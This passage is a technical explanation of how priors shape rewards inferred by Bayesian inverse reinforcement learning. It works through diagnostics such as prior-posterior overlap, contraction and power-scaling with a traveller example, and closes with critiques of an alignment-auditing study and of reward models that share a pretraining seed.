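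In the bicycle example, if the government pays 20 towards each purchase, the analyst adds 20 to −55. The result still differs from the true reward only by shaping, so she correctly predicts who will buy. But if thieves start taking one bicycle in ten each month, the transition probabilities change and the shaping terms no longer cancel. She now overestimates the benefit of keeping a bicycle by 4.5 a month, because her model leaves out the resale value lost when a bicycle is stolen. If roadworks halved the value of riding, she would subtract 2.5 instead of 5. If she compared owners with non-owners, she would understate how much better off owners are by 50.

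She can test the normalisation by replacing the fixed zero with a range. If selling brings in k, the inferred value of a month's riding is 5 + 0.1k, which rises from 5 to 11 as k rises from 0 to 60. The inferred price is 55 + 0.9k. If she finds out that bicycles cost 100, she can solve for k = 50 and no longer needs the normalisation.

Setting a reward to zero is sometimes easier to justify. Rawat and Rust describe a study of people who read fiction in instalments, in which Lee, Sudhir and Wang set the reward for giving up a story to zero and assume that a reader who gives up never returns. This is more plausible than assuming that a bicycle has no resale value, but it still assumes that quitting is worth the same to a reader at every point in the story. Rawat and Rust also mention Cao, Cohen and Szpruch's result that an analyst can recover the reward up to a constant by observing the same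 person in two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities.

### Studies that compare priors

Very few IRL studies refit the same behaviour under several priors. *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Zero-sum Games* (Lin, Beling and Cogill, 2014) has the clearest comparison. Two simulated players play football on a grid of 20 squares, and an analyst infers what each square and each shot is worth to them. She already knows both players' complete policies, so she would learn nothing from watching them play more.

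Lin and colleagues used six Gaussian priors, made from three means and two covariance matrices. The weak mean gave a player 0.8 points whenever he had the ball. The medium mean placed the goals somewhere along the correct ends of the pitch and gave half a point for any shot, and the strong mean placed the goals in exactly the right squares. One covariance matrix treated all the rewards as independent. The other, structured matrix correlated rewards that ought to be equal, on the grounds that a shot's chance of success depends only on where the shooter stands and that all other actions in a given situation earn the same reward.

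The table gives the root-mean-square error in the inferred shot success probabilities. It also gives the share of decided games that a new player, planning with the inferred rewards, won against an opponent who knew the true rewards.

| Prior mean | Covariance | Error in shot probabilities | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Independent | 0.45 | 0% |
| Medium | Independent | 0.22 | 38% |
| Strong | Independent | 0.21 | 38% |
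| Weak | Structured | 0.07 | 50% |
| Medium | Structured | 0.04 | 50% |
| Strong | Structured | 0.03 | 49% |

A player who knew the true rewards won 50 per cent of the time, and one who moved at random won 23 per cent. So with the same complete data, the choice of prior determined whether play was as good as with the true rewards or worse than random. The prior's covariance mattered more than its mean. A prior with no information about where the goals were, but with information about which rewards were equal, did better than one that had the goals exactly right but treated every reward as separate.

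The stronger priors did well because the facts they contained were true. Lin and colleagues didn't test a confident prior with false facts, such as one that placed the goals at the wrong end. They found that the inferred shot probabilities became less accurate when players seldom lost the ball in a tackle, because players then preferred to dribble. Their dribbling revealed little about the value of shots they never took, so the estimates for those shots stayed close to the prior.

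Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, compared their method with Ramachandran and Amir's. Theirs put a uniform Beta prior on each state's reward and also a prior on β. Over 100 random environments, the policies planned from its inferred rewards beat the demonstrator's, while those from Ramachandran and Amir's method on average did not. They believe the older method did badly because of a "very restrictive prior". They may be right, but the experiment can't show it, because the two methods also differed in their likelihoods and starting points, and the true rewards came from a Beta distribution, which favoured the method that assumed one.

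The same problem affects Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's test of hierarchical priors, because they drew their 20 related tasks from a hierarchical model. They found that a hierarchical prior led to smaller losses than a prior that assumed one reward for all the tasks, and that its advantage was larger when there were more tasks. In Choi and Kim's five-state example, a uniform prior did worse than a Gaussian prior centred on the true reward, but a constructed example is little evidence of how often the prior matters in practice.

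Most studies simply pick a prior. Brown and Niekum use a uniform one and leave the effects of alternatives to future work. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also uses a uniform prior, while noting that others are possible. The omission matters because Brown and Niekum want to bound how much return a robot's policy could lose under the demonstrator's unknown reward. They draw rewards from the posterior, compute the loss under each, and report an upper bound on a high quantile of those losses with 95 per cent confidence. This confidence level accounts for the error from drawing a finite number of rewards, but not for the choice of prior, which could change the quantile.

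### Ranges over a class of priors

An analyst who can't defend a single prior can state a class of them and report the lowest and highest posterior probability that any member gives to her conclusion. Statisticians call this robust Bayesian analysis. One common class mixes a baseline prior P₀ with a small share ε of any other distribution Q:

P = (1 − ε)P₀ + εQ

The lowest posterior probability has a simple formula:

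(1 − ε)mp / ((1 − ε)m + εL)

Here p is the posterior probability under P₀, m is the average likelihood under P₀, and L is the highest likelihood of any reward that violates the conclusion.

For the traveller on the riverside route, suppose the baseline is Gaussian, with mean 2 for w, mean 1 for v and standard deviation 1 for both. With ε = 0.1, the ranges are as follows.

| Conclusion | 8 safe journeys in 10 | 800 safe journeys in 1,000 |
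|---|---|---|
| w + v exceeds 2 | 95% to 99% | almost exactly 100% |
| w exceeds 2 | 48% to 67% | 20% to 87% |

More data settle the first conclusion but widen the range for the second. The baseline spreads its probability over many totals, and a long record rules out nearly all of them. Q can put its whole share on a pair that fits the record perfectly and violates the second conclusion, such as w = 1 and v = 2.39. As the record grows, that pair fits increasingly well compared with the average reward under the baseline, so L becomes large relative to m.

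Giacomini and Kitagawa avoid this in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models* (2021), which deals with quantities that even unlimited data can only narrow to a set of values. They split the prior into two parts. The analyst keeps a single prior for the part the data can determine, which here is the total w + v. The other part describes how the total divides, which the data cannot revise, and she allows every distribution for it that satisfies the restrictions she is willing to defend.

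Suppose she is sure only that v lies between 0 and 2. After 800 safe journeys in 1,000, the posterior mean of w can be anywhere from 1.39 to 3.39, depending on the prior for the split. The robust credible region, which has at least 95 per cent posterior probability under every allowed prior, runs from 1.23 to 3.54.

They then measure how much the part of the prior that data cannot revise narrows an ordinary credible region. The measure is one minus the ratio of the ordinary region's width to the robust region's width. If the analyst spreads v evenly between 0 and 2 whatever the total, her ordinary 95 per cent region for w runs from 1.42 to 3.35, and the measure is 16 per cent. If she spreads v evenly between 0 and 0.5, the region shrinks to 2.84 to 3.44 and the measure rises to 74 per cent. The second analysis looks far more precise and puts w clearly above 2, but the difference comes from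 the prior, since both analyses use the same thousand journeys.

### When the range is too wide to use

A wide class of priors can give a range of answers too wide to be useful. If v can be anywhere between 0 and 2, the posterior probability that w exceeds 2 ranges from almost 0 to almost 1. Few people would hold the priors that produce the ends of that range. The lower end requires near certainty that the traveller would walk almost 2 extra minutes for the view. An analyst who knows something about how people value scenery ignores that knowledge if she treats such a prior the same as any other.

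If she narrows the class to Gaussian priors and varies only the mean of v, from 0 to 2, she gets the earlier range of 33 to 84 per cent. This range is more informative only because she has ruled out every other shape and spread. Choosing a class because it produces a narrow range is no better than choosing a single prior because it produces a definite answer.

A wide range still reflects the data correctly, because the data contain nothing on how the total divides. The analyst can make the range more useful by starting from a conclusion and finding what restriction on the prior would guarantee it. After the thousand journeys, the probability that w exceeds 2 is at least 95 per cent under every prior that keeps v between 0 and 1.25. To use that result, a reader does not need to accept a particular distribution for v, only to judge whether the traveller might walk more than a minute and a quarter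 out of his way to see a river.

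## Measuring how much of the result comes from the prior

Refitting with other priors shows how much a conclusion can change. An analyst can also use a single fit to compare the posterior for a reward weight with its prior. If the two are nearly the same, she learned little about that weight from watching the demonstrator. Prior dominance occurs when a conclusion comes mainly from the prior, and a reader who sees only the posterior cannot detect it.

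### Prior-posterior overlap

If the analyst draws the prior and posterior densities of a weight on the same axes, the prior-posterior overlap is the area that lies under both curves:

overlap = ∫ min(p(w), p(w | D)) dw

Here p(w) is the prior density and p(w | D) is the posterior density given the observed behaviour D. The overlap is 100 per cent if the two densities are identical and 0 if no value of w is possible under both.

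*Measuring Distribution Similarities Between Samples* gives an equivalent formula for the overlap, one minus half the total area between the curves. The data can therefore have changed the probability of any claim about w by at most one minus the overlap. If the overlap is 63 per cent, no claim's probability has changed by more than 37 percentage points. Switching from minutes to seconds doesn't change the overlap, as long as the analyst converts the prior too.

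In larger problems the analyst has samples from the posterior instead of a formula, so she draws the same number from the prior, smooths each set into a curve, and adds up the smaller of the two heights along a fine grid. The R code in *Trace and density plots from MCMC output* works from two sets of samples, while *postPriorOverlap* also accepts a formula for the prior. The notes to the R code in *Trace and density plots from MCMC output* include a warning about confusing precision with standard deviation. Some fitting programs define a normal distribution by its precision, which is one over the variance, but R uses the standard deviation. A prior with a standard deviation of 2 has a precision of 0.25, so an analyst who copied 0.25 into R would compare her posterior with a prior eight times too narrow.

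### The 35 per cent guideline

The idea comes from *Latent class model diagnosis* by Garrett and Zeger (2000), which deals with models that sort patients into disease categories. According to Cole's lecture slides, *Identifiability*, Garrett and Zeger called a parameter weakly identifiable if its posterior is approximately the same as its prior. By the usual guideline, an overlap above 35 per cent between the two indicates weak identifiability.

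Cole measures the overlap between prior and posterior in a model of yearly counts of adult lapwings. The model contains the survival rates of adults and young birds, and productivity. The last two appear only as a product, so the counts cannot separate them. Their overlaps are 38 and 49 per cent, against 8 per cent for adult survival. Changing the priors moved the estimated survival rate of young birds between 0.27 and 0.42, while the adult estimate stayed at 0.63.

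The guideline gave the right answer there, but the overlap of 38 per cent was barely above the threshold, even though no amount of counting could determine the parameter. Published uses are also inconsistent. *Population estimates of Bornean orang-utans using Bayesian analysis* treats overlaps above 35 per cent as weak, whereas *Using Bayesian evidence synthesis to quantify uncertainty in population trends*, on smoking, treats a value of 0.35 or less as evidence of weak identifiability. The discrepancy may be a mistake or reflect different definitions of the statistic, so readers should check the definition before interpreting the number.

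### The traveller's overlap

The traveller took the safe route on eight of ten journeys, and the logit model with β = 1 gave w = 3.39. Suppose the analyst's prior for w is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, written N(0, 2²). To get a posterior by hand, she can approximate the likelihood by a normal curve centred on 3.39. The information in the journeys, which is one over the variance of that curve, is

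10 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 1.6

The prior's information is 1/2² = 0.25. The two add up to 1.85, so the posterior standard deviation is 1/√1.85 = 0.74. The posterior mean is 2.93, the average of 3.39 and 0 weighted by information. The probability that w exceeds 2 is 0.90, and the overlap is about 24 per cent.

Now suppose she includes the river, with weight v and the same prior. The journeys are informative only about the sum w + v, which has prior variance 4 + 4 = 8 and a posterior with mean 3.14 and standard deviation 0.76. The difference w − v also has prior mean 0 and variance 8. Because the priors on w and v have the same variance, the difference is independent of the sum, so the posterior of w − v is the same as its prior.

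Since w is half the sum plus half the difference, its posterior mean is 1.57 and its standard deviation is 1.46. The probability that w exceeds 2 falls to 0.38, and the overlap rises to about 63 per cent. The guideline therefore flags w only when the model includes scenery.

The overlap depends on the width of the prior. If the analyst raises the prior standard deviation from 2 to 20, the overlap without scenery falls from 24 to 9 per cent, though the probability that w exceeds 2 rises only from 90 to 96 per cent. A vague enough prior will bring the overlap below 35 per cent for any weight that the data determine. A fixed threshold makes more sense for a quantity such as a survival rate, which must lie between 0 and 1, than for a reward weight, which has no natural range.

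Widening the prior also helps by moving the two cases further apart. With scenery in the model, it raises the overlap from 63 to 83 per cent. The direction of the change is more informative than either number.

### Posterior contraction

A simpler measure compares only the spread of the two distributions:

contraction = 1 − (posterior variance / prior variance)

A contraction of 0 means the posterior is as wide as the prior, and a contraction near 1 means it is far narrower. The table gives both measures for the traveller, with standard deviations in brackets.

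| Quantity | Prior mean | Posterior mean | Overlap | Contraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w, scenery left out | 0 (2.00) | 2.93 (0.74) | 24% | 86% |
| w, scenery included | 0 (2.00) | 1.57 (1.46) | 63% | 46% |
| w + v | 0 (2.83) | 3.14 (0.76) | 27% | 93% |
| w − v | 0 (2.83) | 0 (2.83) | 100% | 0% |

The contraction of w cannot exceed 50 per cent, however many journeys are observed on these two routes, because half of w's prior uncertainty comes from w − v, which these journeys do not reduce. A contraction of 46 per cent is therefore already close to the limit, and more data from the same routes would barely improve it.

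*Simulation-based inference of developmental EEG maturation with the spectral graph model*, a study of brain recordings, calls this measure shrinkage and interprets it together with the dependence between parameters. If the posterior shrinks but the parameters remain strongly dependent, the data still cannot determine them individually. With scenery included, the traveller's w and v have a posterior correlation of −0.86, because a higher value of one requires a lower value of the other. *Problematic Posteriors*, part of the manual for the fitting program Stan, calls the resulting shape a ridge. Correlated predictors in ordinary regressions produce the same shape.

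The analyst can detect a ridge by widening the prior and checking whether the posterior standard deviation grows. *How to think about "identifiability" in Bayesian inference?* (2014) suggests defining a parameter as weakly identified if it becomes unidentified as the prior's width goes to infinity. When the prior standard deviations for w and v go from 2 to 20, the posterior standard deviation of w goes from 1.46 to 14.15. Without scenery, it goes from 0.74 to 0.79, so the analyst can tell the two cases apart without a threshold.

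Contraction does not measure the strength of the traveller's preferences. If he tossed a coin each morning and took the safe route on five journeys in ten, the information would be 10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5, and the contraction without scenery would be 91 per cent, which is more than his actual choices produced. An even split is informative under the logit model because it implies that w is close to 2.

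### Raising the prior or the likelihood to a power

Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, raise either the prior or the likelihood to a power α close to 1 and leave the other unchanged. Raising a normal prior to the power α changes its standard deviation from σ to σ/√α, so an α above 1 narrows the prior. Raising the likelihood to the power α is like observing α times as many journeys.

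The method usually needs no refitting. The analyst weights each existing posterior sample by p(w)^(α − 1) to change the prior, or by P(D | w)^(α − 1) to change the likelihood. The weighted samples approximate the new posterior. With the traveller's N(0, 2²) prior and α = 1.25, a sampled w of 4 counts 69 per cent as much as a sampled w of 2. The team's software smooths extreme weights and warns the user when the result is unreliable.

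For the traveller, the exact answers under the normal approximation are as follows, again with standard deviations in brackets.

| Change | w, scenery left out | w, scenery included |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.93 (0.74) | 1.57 (1.46) |
| Prior to the power 0.8 | 3.01 (0.75) | 1.59 (1.63) |
| Prior to the power 1.25 | 2.83 (0.72) | 1.54 (1.32) |
| Likelihood to the power 0.8 | 2.83 (0.81) | 1.54 (1.48) |
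| Likelihood to the power 1.25 | 3.01 (0.67) | 1.59 (1.46) |

In Kallioinen and colleagues' interpretation, the data dominate if only the likelihood makes a difference. If both the prior and the likelihood do, the prior and the data probably conflict. If the prior makes a difference and the likelihood makes little or none, the data are uninformative relative to the prior.

With scenery included, the traveller's data are clearly uninformative. Changing the prior moves the standard deviation of w between 1.32 and 1.63, while changing the likelihood hardly affects it. Without scenery, the table shows a mild conflict between the prior and the data. Strengthening the prior lowers the mean and strengthening the likelihood raises it, because the prior is centred on indifference to risk. Near α = 1, the mean moves by 0.27, or 0.37 posterior standard deviations, for each doubling of the prior's power.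 The team's default threshold corresponds to a shift of roughly 0.3 for a standard normal distribution, so the software would probably issue a warning.

Their first case with real data is an unintended conflict between the prior and the data. They predicted body fat from 13 measurements, such as age, height and wrist girth, and gave every coefficient an N(0, 1) prior. The estimates looked reasonable, but the coefficient for wrist girth was sensitive to both the prior and the likelihood. Wrist girth varies much less than abdomen girth (a variance of 0.83 against 102.65), so its coefficient has to be larger to have the same effect, and the shared prior was pulling it toward zero. With priors scaled to each measurement, the coefficient went from −1.45 to −1.86 and the sensitivity to the prior disappeared. An analyst who puts one prior on the weights of differently scaled reward features can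 make the same mistake.

In another case, the data were uninformative: a model used six measurements to tell 100 genuine banknotes from 100 counterfeit ones. Every coefficient was sensitive to the prior and most were insensitive to the likelihood, because the measurements separated the two groups perfectly. With perfect separation, larger coefficients always fit better, so only the prior keeps them finite. The same happens in IRL if the demonstrator never errs.

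### Limits of power-scaling

Power-scaling cannot test the uniform priors that many IRL studies use, because a uniform prior stays the same when raised to a power. If the traveller always takes the safe route and the analyst assumes that he is perfectly rational, every likelihood is 0 or 1, and these values don't change when raised to a power either. Power-scaling would then find no sensitivity to the prior or the likelihood, even though the probability that w exceeds 3 depends heavily on where the uniform prior ends. Kallioinen and colleagues expect cases with neither sensitivity to show up as problems in fitting the model, but this model fits without trouble.

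A diagnostic based on small changes to the prior can also miss the effect of large ones. In a study of children with ear infections, the team deliberately tried an unreasonable prior for how much the children varied. The diagnostic flagged that parameter but not the treatment effects, even though the treatment effects differed from those under reasonable priors. In a hierarchical model, the analyst should scale only the top-level prior, because scaling the lower levels too would change some parameters twice.

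Power-scaling the likelihood does not test the noise model. It has the same effect as observing more journeys by the same traveller, without making the traveller more reliable. Setting α = 1.25 leaves the best-fitting w at 3.39, whereas raising the reliability parameter β to 1.25 lowers it to 3.11.

Kallioinen and colleagues caution against adjusting priors until the warnings stop. They changed the body-fat prior because it was stronger than they had intended, but they say the change might have been wrong if they had based the original prior on existing knowledge. If the traveller's analyst had good reasons to expect a w near 0, the analyst should keep the prior and report the conflict as a finding.

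### Fitting with the data removed

The analyst can also delete the likelihood and run the same program to get the result from the prior alone. For the traveller, this prior-only fit gives a 16 per cent probability that w exceeds 2. Adding the ten journeys raises the probability to 90 per cent without scenery and to 38 per cent with it. The journeys therefore multiply the prior odds by 46 without scenery and by 3.3 with it.

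She can find the 16 per cent without a program. But a target conclusion such as "the best plan keeps the cup away from the laptop" depends on many weights at once and on the robot's planning, so she can't read its prior probability off the individual priors. She can estimate it by sampling rewards from the prior, planning with each, and counting how often the conclusion holds. If it holds in 85 per cent of the plans before the robot has seen any behaviour, a posterior probability of 90 per cent means the behaviour added little support.

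A large change from this baseline does not prove that the conclusion came from the data. In the last section's riverside route example, the prior mean for w was 2, so a prior-only fit gives a 50 per cent probability that w exceeds 2, whatever the analyst assumes about scenery. Adding the journey data changed that probability, but her prior mean for v determined whether it rose or fell.

### Auditing the objectives of language models

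Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) use Bayesian IRL in *The Alignment Auditor* to infer the objectives a language model learned in training, and they track contraction as evidence that the inferred objectives are becoming less ambiguous. They tested models from the Pythia, SmolLM and Llama families, with 70 million to 8 billion parameters.

In the main experiment, the team trained each model to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward, so they knew the true reward. They then had the original and detoxified models each continue the same prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 99,000 prompts, for about 20 tokens (word fragments). To infer the reward, they treated the detoxified model's text as the preferred one in each pair. The inferred reward is a weighted sum of the language model's internal features, with a normal prior centred on zero for every weight.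 The noise model is the logistic one that most studies of comparisons use.

They divided the pairs into five equal rounds and used the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. They measured contraction by the log-determinant of the posterior covariance, which in their set-up is the sum of the log variances of the weights. It fell in every round. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, it ended at −897, compared with −196 after a single round of inference.

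| Llama, 1 billion parameters | Single round | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Log-determinant | −196 | −897 |
| Picks the detoxified text in a pair | 76.0% | 75.2% |
| Ranks a non-toxic text above a toxic one | 79.5% | 83.2% |

Bou and colleagues conclude that sequential updating dramatically reduces the ambiguity of the reward. There are several reasons to doubt that interpretation.

The numbers look large because they are sums over many weights. If the features are the 2,048 numbers in that model's hidden state, a difference of 701 is 0.34 per weight, which means the average variance was about 29 per cent lower. The team also describes the posterior for the 8-billion-parameter model as tighter, at −1,285. But that model's hidden state is twice as wide, so on the same assumption its log-determinant is −0.31 per weight, which is less tight than the smaller model's −0.44.

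Dividing the data into rounds should not matter either, because by Bayes' theorem five batches of two journeys give exactly the same posterior as one batch of ten. If the single round used all the pairs, the gap between −196 and −897 must come from the approximation or from how long the optimiser ran. If it used fewer pairs, the gap reflects the amount of data.

The most serious problem is that contraction in every round was guaranteed. The team approximated the posterior with an independent normal distribution for each weight. In the best such approximation, a weight's precision equals its previous precision plus the average curvature of the logistic likelihood, which is never negative, whichever text in a pair is labelled as preferred. A fully optimised fit would therefore have contracted in all five rounds even if the labels had been random. Bou and colleagues treat any expansion as a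 sign of conflicting data or a misspecified reward, but here it would only mean that the optimiser had not finished.

Treating the weights as independent also hides ridges. For the traveller's w and v, the approximation measures how much w could vary if v were fixed. It gives each weight a standard deviation of 0.74 after ten journeys, half the correct 1.46, and 0.08 after 1,000 journeys, 800 of them safe. Both weights would appear almost exactly known, though the journeys cannot separate them at all. An exact log-determinant would not solve this, because it can fall without limit as w + v becomes more certain, even if the distribution of w − v stays at its prior.

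The team also has stronger evidence, from retraining the original 1-billion-parameter model with the mean of the inferred reward. With the reward from the first round, the model learned to avoid toxicity by writing broken fragments such as "Edit. And". With the rewards from later rounds, it wrote fluent text, and toxicity fell about as much as with the true classifier, averaged over five runs. Retraining tests the reward on text unlike the recorded pairs, which contraction cannot do. It does not test the posterior's width, because the training used only the mean. The mean may have improved simply because later rounds added data.

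The team also inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts, and found that the uncertainty of the inferred reward identified the resulting texts much better than the toxicity classifier did. The area under the curve was 0.86 to 0.88 for the uncertainty and at most 0.58 for the classifier, where guessing gives 0.5. They also report a correlation of 0.989 between this uncertainty and a text's distance from the training data. The method itself produces some of this correlation, because the variance of a weighted sum grows with the size of the features, so the correlation is weak evidence that the uncertainty shows where the inferred reward fails.

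A second experiment, on helpfulness, gave similar contraction but lower accuracy, with about 73 per cent of pairs correct. Bou and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted sum of fixed features is restrictive and that poor features can hide the structure of a task. Contraction can show that the pairs narrowed the range of weights under the assumed features and noise model. To find out how much of the narrowing came from the preferences, the team could repeat all five rounds with randomly swapped labels and compare the results.

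### A strong prior that happens to be right

A high overlap does not always mean that the result comes from the prior. Cole warns that the overlap can mislead when the prior and posterior are similar for a legitimate reason. Suppose the traveller's analyst had already studied similar people and chose the prior N(3.4, 0.5²). After the ten journeys, the posterior mean is still 3.40, the standard deviation has fallen to 0.42, and the overlap is 92 per cent. But the journeys alone give a 96 per cent probability that w exceeds 2. The prior and the data separately support the conclusion, which the analyst can confirm by refitting with a weaker prior.

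Cole also describes data cloning, which tests whether the data could determine a weight. The analyst copies the record many times, refits as if the copies were new evidence, and checks whether the posterior keeps narrowing. With 100 copies, the posterior standard deviation falls from 0.42 to 0.08 under this strong prior, but only from 1.46 to 1.41 on the riverside route with the N(0, 2²) priors. The copies contain no new evidence about the traveller, so the analyst should discard the cloned estimates after this check.

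### A low overlap borrowed from another weight

A more dangerous error in the other direction can occur if we keep the same ten journeys and the N(0, 2²) prior for w on the riverside route, but narrow the prior for v.

| Standard deviation of the prior for v | Overlap for w | Contraction for w | Probability that w exceeds 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63% | 46% | 38% |
| 1 | 40% | 71% | 65% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 82% | 82% |
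| 0 (scenery left out) | 24% | 86% | 90% |

With a standard deviation of 0.5, almost the whole sum goes to w because the analyst assumed beforehand that the traveller hardly cares about the river. Yet w passes the 35 per cent guideline and has a high contraction, so the journeys seem to have determined it. The overlap for v is about 86 per cent, which would alert her if she looked at it. But in a reward with dozens of features, she might look only at the weight in her target conclusion.

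She also can't assume that an undetermined quantity will keep its prior. *Practical identifiability in the frame of nonlinear mixed effects models* gives two conditions for this. The priors must be independent, and the possible values of one parameter must not depend on those of another. The difference w − v met the first condition only because the priors for w and v were equally wide. If the standard deviation for v is 1, the mean of w − v moves from 0 to 1.81, because a large sum then probably comes from w. This shift is not evidence about how the traveller divides his concern between safety and scenery.

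Kallioinen and colleagues suggest computing uncorrelated combinations of the weights from the posterior samples and testing those instead of the individual weights. With equally wide priors for the traveller, the combinations are w + v and w − v, and the data clearly inform only the sum. Such combinations become hard to interpret as the number of weights grows, and the team then recommends testing the quantity of interest directly, which for a reward is the target conclusion.

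### An informative posterior under the wrong noise model

How informative the ten journeys are depends on the noise model, which every measure so far takes as given. Under the logit model, w without scenery has an overlap of 24 per cent and probably exceeds 2. In the perturbation test, the conclusion reversed when habit was assumed to decide 70 per cent of the journeys. Under that assumption, the same record and prior give an overlap of about 93 per cent (calculated without the normal approximation, which is poor in this case). The probability that w exceeds 2 is then about 10 per cent, lower than the prior probability of 16 per cent.

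The analyst could catch the error in a simulation. The study of brain recordings pairs contraction with a z-score, which is the distance between the posterior mean and the true value, measured in posterior standard deviations. Suppose the simulated traveller has a strong habit and a true w of 1.31. With eight safe journeys in ten, the logit analysis gives a contraction of 86 per cent and a z-score of 2.2. With 800 in 1,000, it gives a contraction of 99.8 per cent and a z-score of 26. For a real traveller, whose true w is unknown, the analyst could calculate only the contraction.

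## When several inferred rewards agree

Overlap and contraction describe one posterior at a time. An analyst who infers rewards for several travellers, or one traveller's reward by several methods, may also gain confidence when the results agree. That confidence is justified only if the results could have disagreed. Fits that share a prior, a feature list or a noise model may agree because of that shared assumption.

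### Two travellers who choose differently

Suppose one traveller takes the safe route on eight of ten journeys and another takes it on two of ten. Under the logit model with β = 1, the estimate of w is 3.39 for the first traveller and 0.61 for the second, on opposite sides of 2.

The analyst thinks that most people would give up about 3 minutes to avoid a unit of risk, so she uses the prior N(3, 0.3²) for both people. With the normal approximation from the last section, each record supplies information of 1.6 and the prior supplies 1/0.3² = 11.1. The posterior means are 3.05 and 2.70 (an exact calculation gives 2.60 for the second). Under both posteriors, the probability that w exceeds 2 is about 99 per cent or more, so the two people now seem to want nearly the same thing even though they made opposite choices.

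The prior shrinks the gap between the travellers. The gap between their posterior means is the gap between their separate estimates, 2.77, multiplied by the posterior contraction. Contraction is 12.6 per cent under this prior, so the gap is 0.35. Under the wider prior N(3, 2²), contraction is 86 per cent and the gap is 2.4.

| Prior for w | Prior probability that w exceeds 2 | Posterior mean, 8 safe in 10 | Posterior mean, 2 safe in 10 |
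|---|---|---|---|
| N(3, 0.3²) | over 99.9% | 3.05 | 2.70 |
| N(3, 2²) | 69% | 3.33 | 0.94 |
| N(1, 0.3²) | under 0.1% | 1.30 | 0.95 |

### How much agreement to expect anyway

Before interpreting the agreement, the analyst needs to know how much of it her method would produce without data. She can start with prior-only fits. Comparing posterior means is useless here, because with no journeys both are exactly 3 and so agree perfectly. The probability that both travellers have a w above 2 is more informative. Under the narrow prior, this probability is 99.9 per cent before she sees any journeys and about 99 per cent afterwards, so the data have slightly weakened the conclusion that the two fits seem to confirm. Under the wide prior, it falls from 48 per cent to 7 per cent.

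She can also simulate pairs of travellers with different rewards and count how often their estimates agree. With w = 3.39 and w = 0.61, the two estimates fall on the same side of 2 in about 4 per cent of cases under the wide prior and in every case under the narrow prior. Under the narrow prior, even a traveller who never takes the safe route in ten journeys gets an estimate of 2.45 and a 95 per cent probability that w exceeds 2. No pair of ten-journey records could produce disagreement under that prior, so the agreement is not evidence that the travellers' rewards are similar.

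Shuffling journeys between the travellers tests whether the two really differ. The analyst pools the 20 journeys, deals them at random into two sets of ten, and refits. The refits show how far apart two identical travellers would seem by chance. A split at least as uneven as 8 and 2 turns up in only 2.3 per cent of shuffles, so these two probably do differ. The narrow prior doesn't mask the difference, because it shrinks the shuffled gaps along with the real one. If the real gap had been typical of the shuffled ones, the travellers might have been alike, or the records might have been too short to tell. The analyst should shuffle only journeys that offered the same options, or she will mistake differences between routes for differences between people.

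When each traveller has faced many different routes, the analyst can instead shuffle each traveller's choices at random among his own journeys. This keeps his overall share of safe journeys but breaks any link between his choices and the risk, scenery or travel time of the routes he was offered. If the inferred rewards still agree after the shuffle, that agreement can't have come from how travellers responded to those features.

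### Changing what the fits share

If the baselines show agreement worth explaining, the analyst can look for its source by changing a shared assumption and refitting. If the agreement persists, it comes from the data, at least with respect to that assumption; otherwise it came from the assumption. For example, replacing the prior N(3, 0.3²) with N(3, 2²) moves the second traveller's estimate from 2.70 to 0.94, so his agreement with the first traveller came from the prior.

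In the last row of the table, she keeps the prior narrow but moves its mean from 3 to 1. The travellers' estimates of w are still close to each other, at 1.30 and 0.95, but both are now below 2. She should therefore check whether the agreed conclusion persists, as well as whether the rewards stay close together.

Using the same noise model for both travellers can mislead her in a similar way. Suppose both take the safe route on eight of ten journeys. Because their records are identical, their estimates are equal under any noise model she applies to both: 3.39 under the logit model, or 1.31 if habit decides 70 per cent of journeys. But the two people may not err in the same way. If habit decides 70 per cent of one traveller's journeys and none of the other's, the same records imply 1.31 for the first and 3.39 for the second. So she should also vary the noise model for one traveller at a time.

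More data will eventually remove some kinds of false agreement. If the travellers took the safe route on 800 and 200 of 1,000 journeys, the narrow prior would give estimates of about 3.4 and 0.8. But no amount of data will remove agreement about something the data cannot determine. On the riverside route with equally wide priors, for example, the posterior mean of w − v equals the prior mean for every traveller, whatever he does.

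### Reward models that share a pretraining seed

Researchers have measured the effect of a shared starting point most directly in language-model reward models. A reward model is a neural network that scores texts. Developers usually build one by taking a language model already trained on a large body of text (pretraining) and adjusting it to fit people's comparisons between texts (fine-tuning). The pretrained network acts somewhat like a prior, because it influences the scores wherever the comparisons don't determine them.

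Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five copies of the same network from different random seeds and fine-tuned each five times, again with different seeds. The pretraining seed determined the network's initial values and which sample of the text it saw. This gave 25 reward models for each task at each of three sizes. On comparisons like those in training, the 25 models performed almost equally well. The largest models, with 3 billion parameters, predicted people's choices between summaries with an accuracy of 71.4 per cent, and the standard deviation across all 25 was 0.8 points.

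The team then used each reward model to pick the best of many candidate texts. The table shows how often two models picked the same one.

| Task | Model size (parameters) | Same pretraining seed | Different pretraining seeds | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 64 summaries | 220 million | 58.9% | 30.3% | 1.6% |
| | 770 million | 54.6% | 26.0% | 1.6% |
| | 3 billion | 43.3% | 26.2% | 1.6% |
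| Best of 32 helpful replies | 220 million | 54.8% | 31.8% | 3.1% |
| | 770 million | 50.6% | 32.4% | 3.1% |
| | 3 billion | 46.6% | 34.5% | 3.1% |

Models that share a pretraining seed agree 12 to 29 percentage points more often than models that don't, which is a large effect for something unrelated to what people prefer. Models with different seeds also agree far more often than chance, but this study design can't show why. Their shared preference data should make them agree, but so could the network architecture and source of pretraining text they also share.

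Reward models with the same pretraining seed share errors too. When a 3-billion-parameter model was used to pick the highest-scoring of 64 summaries, its scores for the picked summaries averaged 2.88. Other models with the same pretraining seed gave them an average of 2.63, and models with different seeds gave them 2.35, although all three averages were 0.67 for summaries picked at random. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that the same-seed models overestimate the picked summaries' true quality. The different-seed scores are also only estimates, so they may be too high as well.

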